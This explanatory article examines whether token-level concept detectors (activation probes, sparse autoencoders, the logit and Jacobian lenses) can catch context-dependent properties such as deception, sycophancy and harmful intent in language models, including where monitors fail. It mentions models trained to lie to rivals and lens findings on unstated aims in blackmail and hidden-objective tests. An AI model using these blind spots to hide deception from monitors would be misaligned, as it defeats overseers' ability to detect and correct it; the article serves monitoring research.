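# Can token-level concept detectors catch properties that exist only in context?

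## What is a token-level concept detector, and which properties exist only in context?

A token-level concept detector is a rule that scores a concept inside a language model one token position at a time. A token is the unit of text that the model reads and writes, such as a word, part of a word or a punctuation mark. The concept might be "France" or "deception". The score comes from numbers that the model already computes as it processes text, so the detector needs very little extra compute. *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes* (McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues, 2025) estimates that such detectors use about a million times less compute than a separate language model that reads and judges the same conversation.

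Safety teams would like to use such detectors to find properties such as harmful intent, lying and manipulation, few of which belong to any single word. For example, "Yes, go ahead" can approve a picnic or a burglary, depending on the preceding question. Such a property is context-only, meaning that the separate words don't determine it, because it depends on how they relate, on intent, on earlier turns or on facts outside the text. Whether a token-level detector can catch it depends first on how much information about the text a single token position contains.

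### How context gets into one position

Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer keeps one vector of numbers for each token position and updates it through a stack of layers. This vector is called the residual stream, and its value at one position and layer is called an activation. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* says that at the first layer the vector encodes "little more than the identity of the current token". By the last layer, a fixed matrix can turn the vector into a score for every possible next token.

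Attention accounts for much of the change in between. At each layer, the model compares a position with itself and every earlier position, then adds a weighted mixture of their contents to the current vector. Another part of the layer then transforms each position separately. After a few layers, a word's vector contains a good deal of information about the text before it but none about the text after it, because positions in these models don't attend to later ones.

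Grindrod (2026) illustrates the effect with a thought experiment in *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models*. In "Edith got a toy lion for her birthday", the vector for "lion" might lose a component like *ferocious* and gain one like *cuddly*. Older measurements are consistent with this. *How Contextual are Contextualized Word Representations?* (2019) compares a word's vectors in different contexts, on a scale where 1 means that context makes no difference and 0 means that it makes the most difference possible. The similarity fell from lower to higher layers in all three models, and came close to zero in the last layer of GPT-2. Words like "the" and "of" were among the most context-dependent. The activation at "the" may therefore give a detector more information than the word alone would suggest.

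### Three meanings of "token-level"

Consider the sentence "The player swung his bat at the squeaking, furry bat", and suppose somebody wants to detect mentions of animals.

The strictest kind of token-level detector, such as a list of banned words, scores each word in isolation. It therefore gives "bat" the same score whether the word means the animal or the club used in baseball.

A detector can also be token-level in the sense that it reads only the activation $x_t$ at one position $t$. But $x_t$ depends on every token from the first up to and including position $t$, so the two bats have different activation vectors.

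Finally, "token-level" can mean that the detector's dictionary is fixed: the entry for "animal" is one direction $d$ in activation space, the same in every text. The score is then

$$s_t = d \cdot x_t(w_1, \dots, w_t),$$

where $w_1, \dots, w_t$ are the tokens so far. Here $d$ never changes and the detector reads one position at a time, yet the score can be low at the first bat and high at the second, because $x_t$ has changed. So a detector can be token-level in both of these last senses and still respond to context.

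In *Scaling Monosemanticity*, Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024) found a direction in Anthropic's Claude 3 Sonnet that responds to functions that add numbers. It is active on the name "bar" when the code defines "bar" as addition, but not when the code defines it as multiplication. It is also active when "bar" only calls another function that adds.

Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, ran a stricter test on a small open model from Meta. One of their evaluation sets pairs conversations in which the user's question and the assistant's answer are byte-for-byte identical. Only the system prompt (the instructions that come before the conversation) differs. It describes a situation that makes the answer either honest or deceptive. The detectors scored only the tokens of the answer. A word counter given those tokens could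 do no better than chance, yet four of the five detectors scored deceptive cases above honest ones more than 95 percent of the time.

This shows that information from the earlier prompt reaches the later tokens. It is much less clear whether the detectors had found *deception*, because the set has only 54 examples and shares its format with the training data. In both, only the system prompt varied. On a second set, where the answers themselves differed, the best detector scored about 71 percent.

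A dictionary built from isolated tokens can still pick up some context when the activations it scores come from full sentences. Nalagatla, Evana and Zhang (2026), in *The Signs Were Always There*, pass each vocabulary token through the model alone, after just a start marker, and keep only the plus or minus sign of each number in the resulting activation. They then compare these sign patterns with activations from ordinary text. For words with two senses, a concept's score was higher in the context that fitted it in 69 to 83 percent of cases, compared with 50 percent expected by chance.

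A fixed dictionary does have a measurable cost. Gu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lexical Reference Frames*, work out, for a given word in a given context, the direction along which a small change to the activation would most change the model's score for that word. This direction shifts from one context to the next. Let $\kappa$ be the average cosine between such directions for the same word in different contexts. If $\hat b_i$ are the directions, each scaled to length one, and $\bar b$ is their mean, then a fixed unit vector $r$ has an average cosine with them of

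$$r \cdot \bar b \;\le\; \lVert \bar b \rVert \;\approx\; \sqrt{\kappa}.$$

At mid-depth in the two models studied, the ceiling is 0.30 and 0.35, an angle of roughly 70 degrees. On average, no fixed direction gets closer than that to the way the model itself turns the state into a word. But the bound only limits how closely a direction can imitate that process, and a direction can separate honest from deceptive transcripts very well without resembling how the model would produce any particular word.

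### The three families

Word-indexed dictionaries have one direction for each token in the model's vocabulary. The oldest, the logit lens, applies the model's final output matrix to activations from the middle layers. The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, builds its directions from the average effect of an activation on the tokens the model may output now or later. Both produce a ranked list of words, which a person can read without labelling anything first.

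A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a second network that rebuilds each activation from a few active entries in a long learned list of directions, called features. Templeton and colleagues trained lists of up to 34 million features, of which fewer than 300 were active on an average token. Researchers work out afterwards what each feature stands for, mostly by looking at the texts that activate it. *Persistent Sparse Autoencoders* (Luo, Espinosa Zarlenga and Jamnik, 2026) points out that a standard SAE encodes every token independently, even though the activations integrate the text so far. It also reports that after a feature fires, later activations stay partly aligned with its direction, and that this alignment lasts longer in natural documents than in ones stitched together from unrelated sentences. So traces of earlier text remain in later activations, but the SAE doesn't explicitly represent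 them as persisting.

A probe is a small classifier trained on a model's activations to tell apart labeled examples, such as honest and deceptive replies. The simplest version subtracts the average activation of one class from that of the other and uses the difference as its direction. Logistic regression, the other common choice, fits a boundary between the classes. A probe can target a property that no word in the vocabulary names, but it will also learn whatever else separates the training examples, including accidents of phrasing.

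### From token scores to a decision

Pooling combines the thousands of token scores from a conversation into the single score a monitor usually needs. The common pooling rules are the mean, the maximum, the score at the last token, the highest average in a sliding window, and a weighted average whose weights the probe learns.

The way token scores are combined can change which conversation ranks higher. Suppose a conversation of 1,000 tokens scores 0 everywhere except for ten tokens that score 5. Its mean is 0.05, so it ranks below a ten-token message with one token at 1 and the rest at 0, whose mean is 0.1. Taking the maximum ranks the two correctly, but it also lets one alarming word decide the outcome. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), about probes for Google's Gemini models, deals with this dilution in long contexts by replacing a learned weighted average with the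 highest token score. By contrast, McKenzie and colleagues found that rules using every token did best overall at detecting high-stakes conversations, where a model's output could do substantial real-world harm, probably because the stakes often depend on the whole conversation.

Pooling can also come before the dictionary, but then the detector is no longer token-level. In *Turn-Averaged SAEs for Feature Discovery and Long-Context Attribution*, Der, Kamath and Thompson (2026) trained an SAE on the average activation over a whole turn of conversation and compared it with an ordinary one. One test reply gave 95 as the highest number below 100 without the digit 9 (it is 88). The ordinary SAE's top features covered digits and numerical reasoning, and none represented a mistake. The turn-averaged SAE had an active feature for incorrect answers to this sort of puzzle. The researchers picked the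 example for its contrast, so it is weak evidence of how often this happens.

A detector that gives each conversation one score still needs a threshold above which it raises a flag. Suppose three harmful conversations score 9, 7 and 4, and four harmless ones score 6, 3, 2 and 1. With a threshold of 5, the detector catches two of the three harmful conversations and flags one of the four harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 25 percent. AUROC is the chance that a random positive case scores above a random negative one, with 0.5 for guessing and 1.0 for perfect ranking. Here the harmful conversation scores higher in 11 of the 12 possible harmful-harmless pairs, all but the 4 against the 6, so the AUROC is 11/12, or about 0.92.

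AUROC doesn't determine where to set the threshold, and a probe with a high AUROC can still be a poor monitor. The learned-weight probe that McKenzie and colleagues chose had an average AUROC above 0.95 on their development data. At a false-positive rate of 1 percent, their best probe caught only 43 percent of high-stakes cases on the test data. If one conversation in a thousand were high-stakes, a million conversations would include 1,000 high-stakes ones, and such a probe would catch 430 of them and raise 9,990 false alarms. McKenzie and colleagues therefore propose it as a first filter, followed by a check that uses more compute.

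### Five kinds of context-only property

Some properties depend on the relations between words. "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" contain the same words but report different events. Sycophancy, which means deferring to a user's stated belief over an accurate answer, is also relational. In Bajwa and Poesio's data, a professor says that Bishkek is in Germany, and a reply that agrees is sycophantic, while a reply that agrees with a true claim is not. They call the label "relational, not lexical", and they made 29 percent of their non-sycophantic training examples genuine agreements so that agreement alone would not indicate sycophancy. They did not separately measure whether their probes could distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

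Another example is the *intent behind a request*. Someone who asks "What time does Priya usually leave on Fridays?" may be planning her surprise party or trying to avoid her. Earlier messages may show the reason, or it may not appear anywhere in the conversation.

A *mismatch between what a speaker knows and says* makes a false statement a lie. "There's no cake left" is an honest mistake if the speaker hasn't opened the fridge and a lie if they hid the last slice. A user's knowledge is in the user's head, but if the model produced the sentence, its information about the cake may be in its activations. A detector could then have evidence that no reader of the transcript has.

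Other properties are *patterns over many turns*. For example, a colleague might ask six times to move a meeting back by ten minutes, which adds up to an hour even though no single message asks for that much. Since tokens can't attend to later tokens, activations at the first request cannot contain the pattern, though those at the sixth might.

The hardest kind depends on *facts outside the text*, such as authorisation. "I've lost my key, please let me into flat 12" is reasonable from the tenant and not from a stranger. Schwarz (2026), in *The Entanglement Wall*, writes the general relation as

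$$H = h(T, I, C),$$

where $H$ is the verdict of harmful or harmless, $T$ the text of the request, $I$ the intent and $C$ the context of use, including authorisation, role and target. A probe has only the activations that the text produces. If the tenant and the stranger type the same message after the same conversation, the same model computes the same activations at every position, and every detector that reads them returns the same score. A sentence like "I'm the tenant" would change the activations, but a stranger can type that too. The argument applies equally to any intent that leaves no mark on the text.

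### Two answers to test

There are two competing accounts of what a fixed detector does with properties that do leave a trace in the activation. The optimistic account is that attention has already gathered the relevant facts from the context into the activation, so the detector only has to read the result along a fixed direction. The "bar" feature and the byte-identical answers are evidence for this account.

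On the other account, the context may well be in the activation, but detectors mostly follow wording because wording was enough to separate their training examples. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, accept that the activation at the last token integrates the whole prompt, but still conclude that probes for malicious requests learn "superficial patterns". Simple classifiers that count words and short phrases came close to the probes on the same data, mostly with over 95 percent accuracy. This alone is weak evidence, since two methods can both do well on an easy dataset for different reasons. Stronger evidence is that the probes flagged 40 to 80 percent of harmless requests with alarming vocabulary, such as a question about how to kill a Python process. An experiment to distinguish the two accounts needs pairs of texts with similar topics and form but opposite labels,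 so that the vocabulary reveals as little as possible about the label.

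## What can separate word scores never recover, and what can adding them up recover?

Some limits on token-level detectors follow from arithmetic alone, so they hold for any language model. Researchers proved several of them decades before large language models existed.

### Word order and roles

The simplest detector gives each word a fixed score and adds the scores up. It gives "The dog chased the cat" and "The cat chased the dog" the same total because addition ignores order. Suppose a test has 100 pairs like this one, and the detector should flag only one sentence in each pair. It will flag both or neither, so it gets one of the two right, and its accuracy is exactly 50 percent. Better word scores won't change that, and neither will replacing the sum with a mean, a maximum or any other rule that ignores order.

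Mitchell and Lapata (2008), in *Vector-based Models of Semantic Composition*, raised this problem when averaging was the most common way to combine word vectors into a sentence vector. They quote two sentences from earlier work that use the same words, apart from an extra "a" and a few repeats. One is about an office worker with a drinking problem, and the other is about an office manager who has been drinking and hits a sales worker with a bottle.

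*Linearly Unrecognizable Patterns* (Minsky and Papert, 1967) studies a more general version of this problem for pictures made of black and white squares. It analyses perceptrons, machines that run many small checks on a picture, multiply each result by a weight, add up the products and compare the total with a threshold. The order of a property is the smallest $k$ for which checks on at most $k$ squares each are enough to recognise it, so an order-1 property needs only checks on single squares. Minsky and Papert proved that if an order-1 rule must give the same answer wherever in the frame a figure sits, it can only count black squares and compare the count with a threshold. A list of word scores is limited in much the same way, since it can only count how often each word occurs.

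A detector that reads activations can escape this limit, because the activation at "cat" already depends on the words before it. But an activation can also lose information about how concepts relate. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) starts from the common assumption that an activation is a weighted sum of feature directions. If a model represents a scene by adding a "duck" direction to a "capybara" direction, it gets the same vector whether the duck is sitting on the capybara or the other way around. No readout of that vector, however complex, could tell the two scenes apart. A ranked list of words from the J-lens also doesn't show how the concepts relate, as its developers acknowledge.

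A model can avoid the problem by transforming each feature according to its role before adding. If $x$ is the vector for the animal on top and $y$ the vector for the one underneath, the model could store

$$r = Ax + By,$$

where $A$ and $B$ are two different fixed matrices. "Duck on top" then has the direction $Av_{\text{duck}}$ and "duck underneath" has the direction $Bv_{\text{duck}}$. With suitable matrices these are nearly perpendicular, so a fixed direction can pick out either one. The catch is that the dictionary now needs two entries for "duck", and a detector that has only one of them will miss ducks in the other role. Wattenberg and Viégas note that attention layers do something similar, though not identical, to this.

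Wattenberg and Viégas also describe a mechanism that would be much harder for a token-level detector to catch. Some experiments suggest that models mark two words as belonging together by placing similar vectors at both positions. Only the match matters, so the vectors themselves could be close to random from one text to the next. A fixed direction applied at one position would have nothing stable to detect, but a rule that compared the two positions could find the match. Wattenberg and Viégas call their arguments conjectural, and nobody knows how much of what models represent takes this form.

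### When two facts have to disagree

Lying causes a different problem, unrelated to word order. Suppose a detector adds a score $f$ for what a speaker believes about the cake in the fridge to a score $g$ for what the speaker says about it. Each score is 1 for "there is cake" and 0 for "there is none", which gives four cases.

| Belief | Statement | Case | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| cake | cake | honest | $f(1)+g(1)$ |
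| no cake | no cake | honest | $f(0)+g(0)$ |
| cake | no cake | lie | $f(1)+g(0)$ |
| no cake | cake | lie | $f(0)+g(1)$ |

The two honest scores add up to $f(0)+f(1)+g(0)+g(1)$, and so do the two lying scores. If both lies scored above some threshold and both honest cases scored at or below it, the lying scores would have the larger sum. The sums are equal, so no such threshold exists, whatever $f$ and $g$ are.

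An additive detector can still get three of the four cases right, for example by flagging everything except "no cake, no cake". If the cases are equally common, its accuracy is 75 percent, even though it isn't detecting lying itself. But its AUROC is exactly 0.5, no better than chance. Changing the belief from "no cake" to "cake" shifts the score by the same amount whether it turns an honest statement into a lie or a lie into an honest statement, so for every comparison between a lie and an honest statement that the detector gets right, it gets another wrong.

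The property "exactly one of these two is true" is known as exclusive or, or XOR. Minsky and Papert ruled out an order-1 rule for its opposite, "both or neither", by writing down the four inequalities that such a rule would have to satisfy and noting that they contradict each other. Both properties have order 2, and a single product is enough to fix the problem. If $b$ is the belief and $s$ the statement, then

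$$b + s - 2bs$$

equals 1 for both kinds of lie and 0 for both kinds of honesty. A successful detector therefore needs some quantity that depends on belief and statement jointly. The model may already compute one, in which case a fixed direction can read it. Otherwise the detector has to be nonlinear and do the combining itself.

Products are useful in ordinary language too. Mitchell and Lapata asked 49 volunteers how similar pairs of short sentences were. For instance, "the fire glowed" is close to "the fire burned", while "the face glowed" is closer to "the face beamed". Multiplying the subject's vector by the verb's, entry by entry, matched the ratings better than adding them. In their explanation, multiplication uses one word to pick out the relevant part of the other, while addition combines everything in both. But like addition, entry-by-entry multiplication ignores word order, so it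 would still confuse the dog with the cat.

Other properties need far more than a product of two facts. To decide whether the number of black squares is odd, a perceptron needs at least one check that depends on every square in the picture. Minsky and Papert argued that even the conjunction of two order-1 properties can have an order that grows without limit as the picture gets larger. Each of their two properties compares the number of black squares in two regions. Bruce and Easdown (1992), in *The AND/OR Theorem for Perceptrons*, corrected the proof and obtained a stronger result. In a conversation, the two properties might be "more compliments than criticisms" and "more requests than criticisms". A single weighted count can detect either property, but not whether both hold.

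This limit is less severe than it sounds, because Minsky and Papert's proofs apply only to a single weighted sum. Running two counts and then checking whether both passed takes a second layer, and Minsky and Papert noted that two layers can handle both the odd-or-even problem and the "and" problem. A transformer puts an activation through many nonlinear layers before any detector reads it, so the open question is which combinations the transformer computes in those layers.

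### Do models compute the combinations?

Some evidence suggests that models compute a surprising number of feature combinations. Marks (2024), in *What's up with LLMs representing XORs of arbitrary features?*, reported that linear probes could read the XOR of two unrelated features, such as whether a statement started with "Alice:" and whether it contained "not", even though the model had no obvious use for it. In the comments, a researcher who tried something similar on another model got above 90 percent accuracy on each feature separately but at most 75 percent on the XOR, which an additive rule can match by getting three of the four cases right. Another commenter suggested that XORs appear as a side effect, because a model computes each feature slightly differently when the other is present. If so, a direction for belief-statement mismatch might exist in many models but be weak.

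Claflin (2026), in *Feature Integration Spaces*, looked for joint effects in what a sparse autoencoder (SAE) leaves out. One of his examples is "surprise", which combines with "birthday" to give joy and with "diagnosis" to give anxiety. He added two components to an SAE on a small open model, one that computes weighted sums of features and one that multiplies pairs of them. The sums alone cut the error in the model's predictions by 50.9 percent, and the sums and products together cut it by 51.9 percent. The products therefore made little difference on average, but the average is over ordinary Wikipedia text, where a combination that matters for safety could be too rare to affect it.

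Even when the right information is present, a probe's training data may not determine what the probe picks up. Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, isolates this problem with a game. The prompt gives a model a secret bit, 0 or 1, and then a user who claims to be an ally or a rival asks for it. Jayabahu rewarded the model for telling allies the truth and rivals the opposite. When a probe's training examples all involve allies, the true bit always matches the rewarded answer, so the data don't determine which of the two the probe should follow.

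Jayabahu used the ally-trained probe to find the true bit in conversations with rivals. In one model, trained three times from different random starts, the probe's average AUROC was 0.006, which means it was almost perfectly backwards. A probe trained on both allies and rivals scored 1.000 on the same activations. The true bit is the XOR of the required answer and the user's role (ally or rival), and no weighted sum of those two could have fitted the mixed examples, so the activations must contain something besides those two values.

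The second probe may be reading a stored copy of the bit, since the prompt states it. That probe also had about twice as many training examples, and it detects the bit rather than the lie. In a harder version where the models had to infer the bit, none of them deceived reliably. Still, the game shows that a good score on honest examples can establish little. In another test, two probes both scored perfectly on held-out conversations with allies, but on the same conversations with rivals, one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

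### Adding up weak evidence

Minsky and Papert point out that a weighted sum is the best way to combine statistically independent pieces of evidence. A detector that scores each word separately and adds up the scores is therefore well suited to a property that shows up faintly in many places.

To see how much adding can achieve, suppose a detector gives each message in a conversation one score. The scores are independent and follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. In harmless conversations their average is 0, and in manipulative ones it is $\delta$. After $n$ messages, the totals for the two kinds of conversation differ by $n\delta$ on average, but the standard deviation of each total has grown only to $\sqrt{n}$. The chance that a random manipulative conversation outscores a random harmless one is

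$$\text{AUROC} = \Phi\!\left(\frac{n\delta}{\sqrt{2n}}\right) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\delta\sqrt{n}}{\sqrt{2}}\right),$$

where $\Phi(z)$ is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below $z$.

With $\delta = 0.3$, a single message gives an AUROC of about 0.58, barely better than guessing. Sixteen messages give 0.80 and sixty-four give 0.96. With $\delta = 0$, the AUROC stays at 0.5 however long the conversation gets. A word counter has $\delta = 0$ on the colleague's six requests to move a meeting, because each looks like any other such request. For a detector that reads activations, $\delta$ may no longer be zero by the sixth request.

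Landauer, Laham and colleagues (1997) give an example of weak evidence adding up in *How Well Can Passage Meaning be Derived without Using Word Order?*, where a program graded 94 student essays about the human heart. The program represented each essay as the average of its word vectors, so scrambling the words would not have changed the grade. It graded each essay by averaging the grades that human readers had given the ten most similar essays, then taking into account how much relevant content the essay seemed to contain. Two professional readers' grades correlated at 0.77 with each other, and the program's grades correlated equally well with the readers' average. The program's grades also predicted the same students' results on a separate short-answer test better than the readers' grades did (0.81 against 0.70).

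Presumably this worked because students who understand the heart use different words from students who don't, and a 250-word essay has many places for that difference to show. A safety detector can do well on ordinary data for the same reason. It would lose that advantage against someone who chose words to evade it, or on matched pairs, where Schwarz found that probes lost much of their accuracy.

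### Dilution, and mean against maximum

Adding works much less well when only a few messages contain evidence. If 4 of 64 messages have $\delta = 1$ and the other 60 have $\delta = 0$, the totals differ by 4 on average, but each still has a standard deviation of 8, so the AUROC is $\Phi(4/\sqrt{128})$, or about 0.64. Adding up only the four informative messages would raise the AUROC to 0.92, because the other 60 add only noise.

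Whether taking the maximum instead of the mean helps depends on how concentrated the evidence is, as the same model of 64 independent messages shows. (For conversations of equal length, the mean and the sum give the same ranking.)

| Where the evidence is | AUROC with the mean | AUROC with the maximum |
|---|---|---|
| $\delta = 0.3$ in all 64 messages | 0.96 | 0.69 |
| $\delta = 1$ in 4 messages | 0.64 | 0.61 |
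| $\delta = 4$ in 1 message | 0.64 | 0.95 |

Taking the maximum works very well for finding one glaring message but poorly for detecting a small shift in every message. Neither rule does well in the middle row. Among 64 harmless messages, a few will score above 2 by chance, so a message with $\delta = 1$ doesn't stand out. Slow manipulation could easily look like the first or second row, so detectors that keep only the highest score call for care. Weights learned by the probe can do better than either rule, but only if the activations indicate which messages matter.

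All these figures assume that messages are independent, which real messages aren't. Somebody writing a crime novel may get a slightly raised score on every message, and averaging over more messages won't remove an error they all share. If every pair of scores in a conversation has a correlation of just 0.1, the AUROC for 64 messages with $\delta = 0.3$ falls from 0.96 to about 0.74. Adding more messages barely helps, because the AUROC can't exceed $\Phi(0.3/\sqrt{0.2})$, which is about 0.75. Neighbouring tokens are probably even more alike than neighbouring messages, since their activations draw on nearly the same text. A thousand token scores may therefore contain far less evidence than a thousand independent measurements.

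### Facts that are not there

In the example of the lost key to flat 12, the activations don't contain whether the person asking is a stranger, and no amount of training or pooling can recover that fact. At best, a detector could learn from past cases that, say, 1 percent of such requests come from strangers. That might justify asking everybody for identification, but the detector still couldn't tell which requests came from strangers.

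Schwarz therefore limits his experiments to the request as expressed and does not try to detect hidden intent or real authorisation. A missing fact has to be supplied, for example by adding the tenancy record to the prompt. If the record settles the matter by itself, a database lookup would be enough, without any detector.

### Four conditions for success

For a token-level detector with a fixed direction to catch a context-only property, four things have to be true.

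1. The model computes the property itself, and not only its ingredients. When belief and statement are both readable but no linear probe can find the mismatch, a nonlinear probe may still succeed by doing the combining.
2. The detector has a direction for that property rather than for one that merely coincided with it in training. The way to check is to test on cases where the two come apart, such as the rivals in Jayabahu's game.
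3. The pooling rule preserves the signal. If scores at the right positions separate the two classes and the conversation's overall score doesn't, the pooling is at fault.
4. The facts that settle the property are in view by the time the detector reads the activation. This is the hardest condition to check from the outside, because a detector that fails for lack of facts looks just like one with too little training data or one that reads the wrong layer.

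## How do dictionaries indexed by single words read a model's state?

A researcher can build a word-indexed dictionary from words that the model sees without context. Nalagatla's *Bag of Dims* does this by recording only the signs of single-token activations, as in the method described earlier that Nalagatla helped develop.

To build a detector for "animal", Nalagatla picks 50 animal words and checks each number in the activation separately (one of the models has 2,560 of them). If a number is positive for a share $p_+$ of the animal words and a share $p_-$ of the whole vocabulary, its sign separates the two with

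$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1 + |p_+ - p_-|}{2}.$$

A number that is positive for 80 percent of animal words but 30 percent of all words gets 0.75. The numbers that get at least 0.75 make up the animal pattern. A new activation's score is the share of these numbers that have the expected sign.

Nalagatla tried this on four language models for 175 categories, including emotions and professions. On isolated words, the best single number for a category had an average AUROC of about 0.80, and the full patterns averaged about 0.98. On running text, the full patterns averaged between 0.72 and 0.86 on the three models tested.

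A harder test used 77 words that belong to a category in one sentence but not in another. "Train" scored 0.93 on its category's pattern when it meant the vehicle and 0.45 in "train the network". On three of the four models, the score was higher in the sentence where the word belonged to the category 77 to 80 percent of the time. The fourth and largest, Qwen3-32B, stayed near chance. Nalagatla attributes this to its activations being small relative to its vocabulary, but they are even smaller relative to vocabulary in two of the models that passed, so the failure remains unexplained.

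As with the earlier method, directions built without context usually detected a change of word sense. But word sense is one of the easiest contextual properties to detect, because it concerns what the word itself refers to. There were still errors, and they clustered where both senses were concrete and close in meaning.

### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The logit lens, introduced in 2020, uses the rows of the model's output matrix $W_U$ as its directions, one for each token. Applying $W_U$ to a middle layer's state ranks the tokens by how likely the model would be to output them if the remaining layers did nothing. This works well in late layers, but earlier layers use different directions for the same concepts, so the top-ranked tokens there are often meaningless fragments.

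The Jacobian lens, or J-lens, corrects for this by first translating an activation into the last layer's terms. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* constructs and applies it in five steps:

1. Run the model on a text and choose a layer $\ell$ and a position $t$.
2. Work out how a tiny change to each number in the activation $h_{\ell,t}$ would change each number in the final activation, both at $t$ and at every later position $t'$. These rates of change form a matrix, the Jacobian.
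3. Average the matrices over positions and over 1,000 texts of 128 tokens each:

$$J_\ell = \mathbb{E}_{t,\;t' \ge t,\;\text{text}}\left[\frac{\partial h_{\text{final},t'}}{\partial h_{\ell,t}}\right].$$

4. Multiply a new activation $h$ by this matrix, rescale the result as the model normally does before its output, and apply the output matrix:

$$\text{lens}(h) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U\,\text{norm}(J_\ell h)\big).$$

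5. Sort the tokens by score and read the top of the list.

If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, which leaves every activation unchanged, this is the logit lens. Including later positions matters because a model may compute a concept at one position and use it only several words later.

The averaging separates what a direction generally stands for from what it happens to do in one text. Suppose that strengthening a direction raises the score of "France" by 2 in each of three texts, and raises "Paris" by 3 in one of them, a text about capitals, but not at all in the other two. "Paris" looks like the better name for the direction in the text about capitals, but on average "France" gains 2 and "Paris" only 1.

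The averaged dictionary is the same for every text, so context can affect the reading only through the activation $h$, but that effect can be large. In one pair of prompts, a user reports taking either a standard or a dangerous dose of a painkiller and adds that the pain is gone. At the word "is", the J-lens listed words like "safe" and "maximum" for the standard dose and "unsafe" and "dangerous" for the other. For the same model before it was trained as an assistant, the listed words were "pain", "now" and "feels" in both cases. So the dictionary needs no entry for "this particular dose is dangerous", provided that the model itself classifies the dose as dangerous.

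*J-Space* (2026), an explainer on the model-sharing site Hugging Face, compares the two lenses on Gemma 3 4B, a small open model from Google with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". With the logit lens, "spider" and "legs" appeared only after layer 26. With the J-lens, "Spiders" appeared at layer 21 and topped the list from layers 22 to 24, before words like "legs" and "claws" replaced it.

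An alternative is the tuned lens, which roughly amounts to fitting a matrix at each layer to predict the model's final output. Because it is fitted to the output, it can miss the intermediate steps. On a question where the model had to think of Mars before answering "red", the tuned lens gave "red" from about a third of the way through the model, while the J-lens gave "color", then "Mars", then "red". A safety monitor usually needs the intermediate steps, because the answer is already visible in the output.

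A word on the list could still be a by-product that the model never uses. To check, the J-lens's developers swapped one word's share of the activation for another's, leaving the rest unchanged. Asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has, Claude Sonnet 4.5 normally answers 8. When they swapped "spider" for "ant", it answered 6. Across 50 questions with an unstated middle step, such swaps produced the matching new answer 70 percent of the time. In a related test, swaps mostly failed when the original word had only a weak presence in the activation.

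### How much of the state the lists cover

The J-lens doesn't work at every depth. Its lists are mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers, and in the last few they mainly give the next token. Its developers don't know whether the early layers lack concepts that the model could name or whether the lens fails to read them.

To estimate how many words are active at once in the intermediate layers, researchers rebuilt activations from J-lens directions, adding more until the next one helped no more than a random direction would. The median was about 25 words, which may represent fewer than 25 ideas because several words may together represent one.

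An experiment with lists gives a better sense of the capacity. As the model read a list of unrelated words, only about six of the words read so far were in the lens's top 25 at any comma, even counting words that appeared at only one middle layer. At a single layer, the number was one or two. When every word came from one category, such as animals, nearly all 80 words appeared within the first few items, including ones the model had not yet read, so the lens was in effect showing the category. When the list switched from animals to colours, reading one colour displaced most of the animals.

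A monitor that reads only the end of a conversation could therefore miss a topic that dominated the list a few sentences earlier. The topic may still influence the reply, because attention can retrieve it from earlier positions.

The active words also explain little of the activation's variance, at most 10 percent more than random directions do. J-space is the developers' name for the set of activations that a few J-lens directions can combine to form. To measure how much of the model's representation of a single concept falls inside it, they recorded the activation after the prompt "Tell me about" followed by the concept, then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. The median share of variance inside the J-space was only 6 to 7 percent.

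*J-Space* points out that a component's share of variance doesn't measure its share of the model's information. The small part inside the J-space has most of the effect on which concept the model names. The developers asked the model to think of something, such as a sport, and then replaced that concept with another before it answered. The new concept appeared among the model's top five outputs 59 percent of the time when they replaced only the part inside the J-space, and 5 percent of the time when they replaced only the remainder, with the change scaled to the same size. The lens is a good way to read what the model could readily say, but much of what the model represents lies outside the J-space.

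### Properties that the model uses without naming

The lens can miss grammatical properties. The model read the same short passage after being asked either to predict the next word or to name that word's part of speech. When it was asked to predict the word, it correctly chose an adjective, "unacceptable", but "adjective" was not among the lens's top ten words anywhere in the passage. When it was asked for the part of speech, words for "adjective" appeared at three positions. The same happened with verb tense. For four other properties, including dialect and tone, the name appeared at few or no positions until a question asked for it.

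The model used the property in both cases, and the passages were identical, so the difference came from the question. Similarly, when the model continued a text with lines of a fixed width, it broke the lines in about the right place, but the lens showed no numbers. When asked how long a line was, the model answered 46, and the lens showed numbers at twenty positions.

A probe can detect a property that the activation contains in a form the lens does not read. The developers built a probe for past tense and removed the part of it that lay in the J-space. A real past-tense sentence still raised the probe's score by six standard deviations, while "past" remained far down the lens's list.

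The opposite error also occurs. Telling the model to imagine that some JavaScript code was Python raised "python" in the lens but barely moved a probe for Python code. Merely naming a concept in the prompt, with no instruction about it, brought it to the top of the list on most trials while the model copied an unrelated sentence. It got there about as often when the prompt told the model not to think about it. The effect shrank much only when the prompt called the concept irrelevant to the task.

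Both errors are a problem for a safety monitor. "Deception" could be missing from the list because the model relies on the property without naming it, or present because a user mentioned it, for example in a sincere promise not to deceive anyone.

Placing a question before the conversation might bring out a missing name, but it would change the activations, so the monitor would no longer be reading the ones that produced the original reply. A question that contained the word "deception" could also put that word on the list by itself. An open question such as "What is going on here?" would avoid this, but it would still change the activations.

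The lens has revealed unstated aims in tests of blackmail, fabrication and hidden objectives, but its developers don't claim that it reveals every such aim. They warn that a harmful behaviour might become so well practised during training that it runs without using the J-space, as line-breaking seems to do. If the lens shows no such aim, that is therefore only weak evidence that the model has none.

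### Phrases and relations

A dictionary of single tokens has no entry for a concept that takes several tokens to write. "Photosynthesis" appears as "phot". "Prompt injection", which means hiding instructions in text that a model will read, appears as "prompt" and "injection". A person can put the two together, but an automatic rule that matches only "injection" might flag text about vaccines as an attack.

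The list also leaves out how its words relate, so a reader who sees "Ana", "Ben" and "lie" can't tell who is lying to whom. Some lists make no sense, and the developers have not measured how often this happens.

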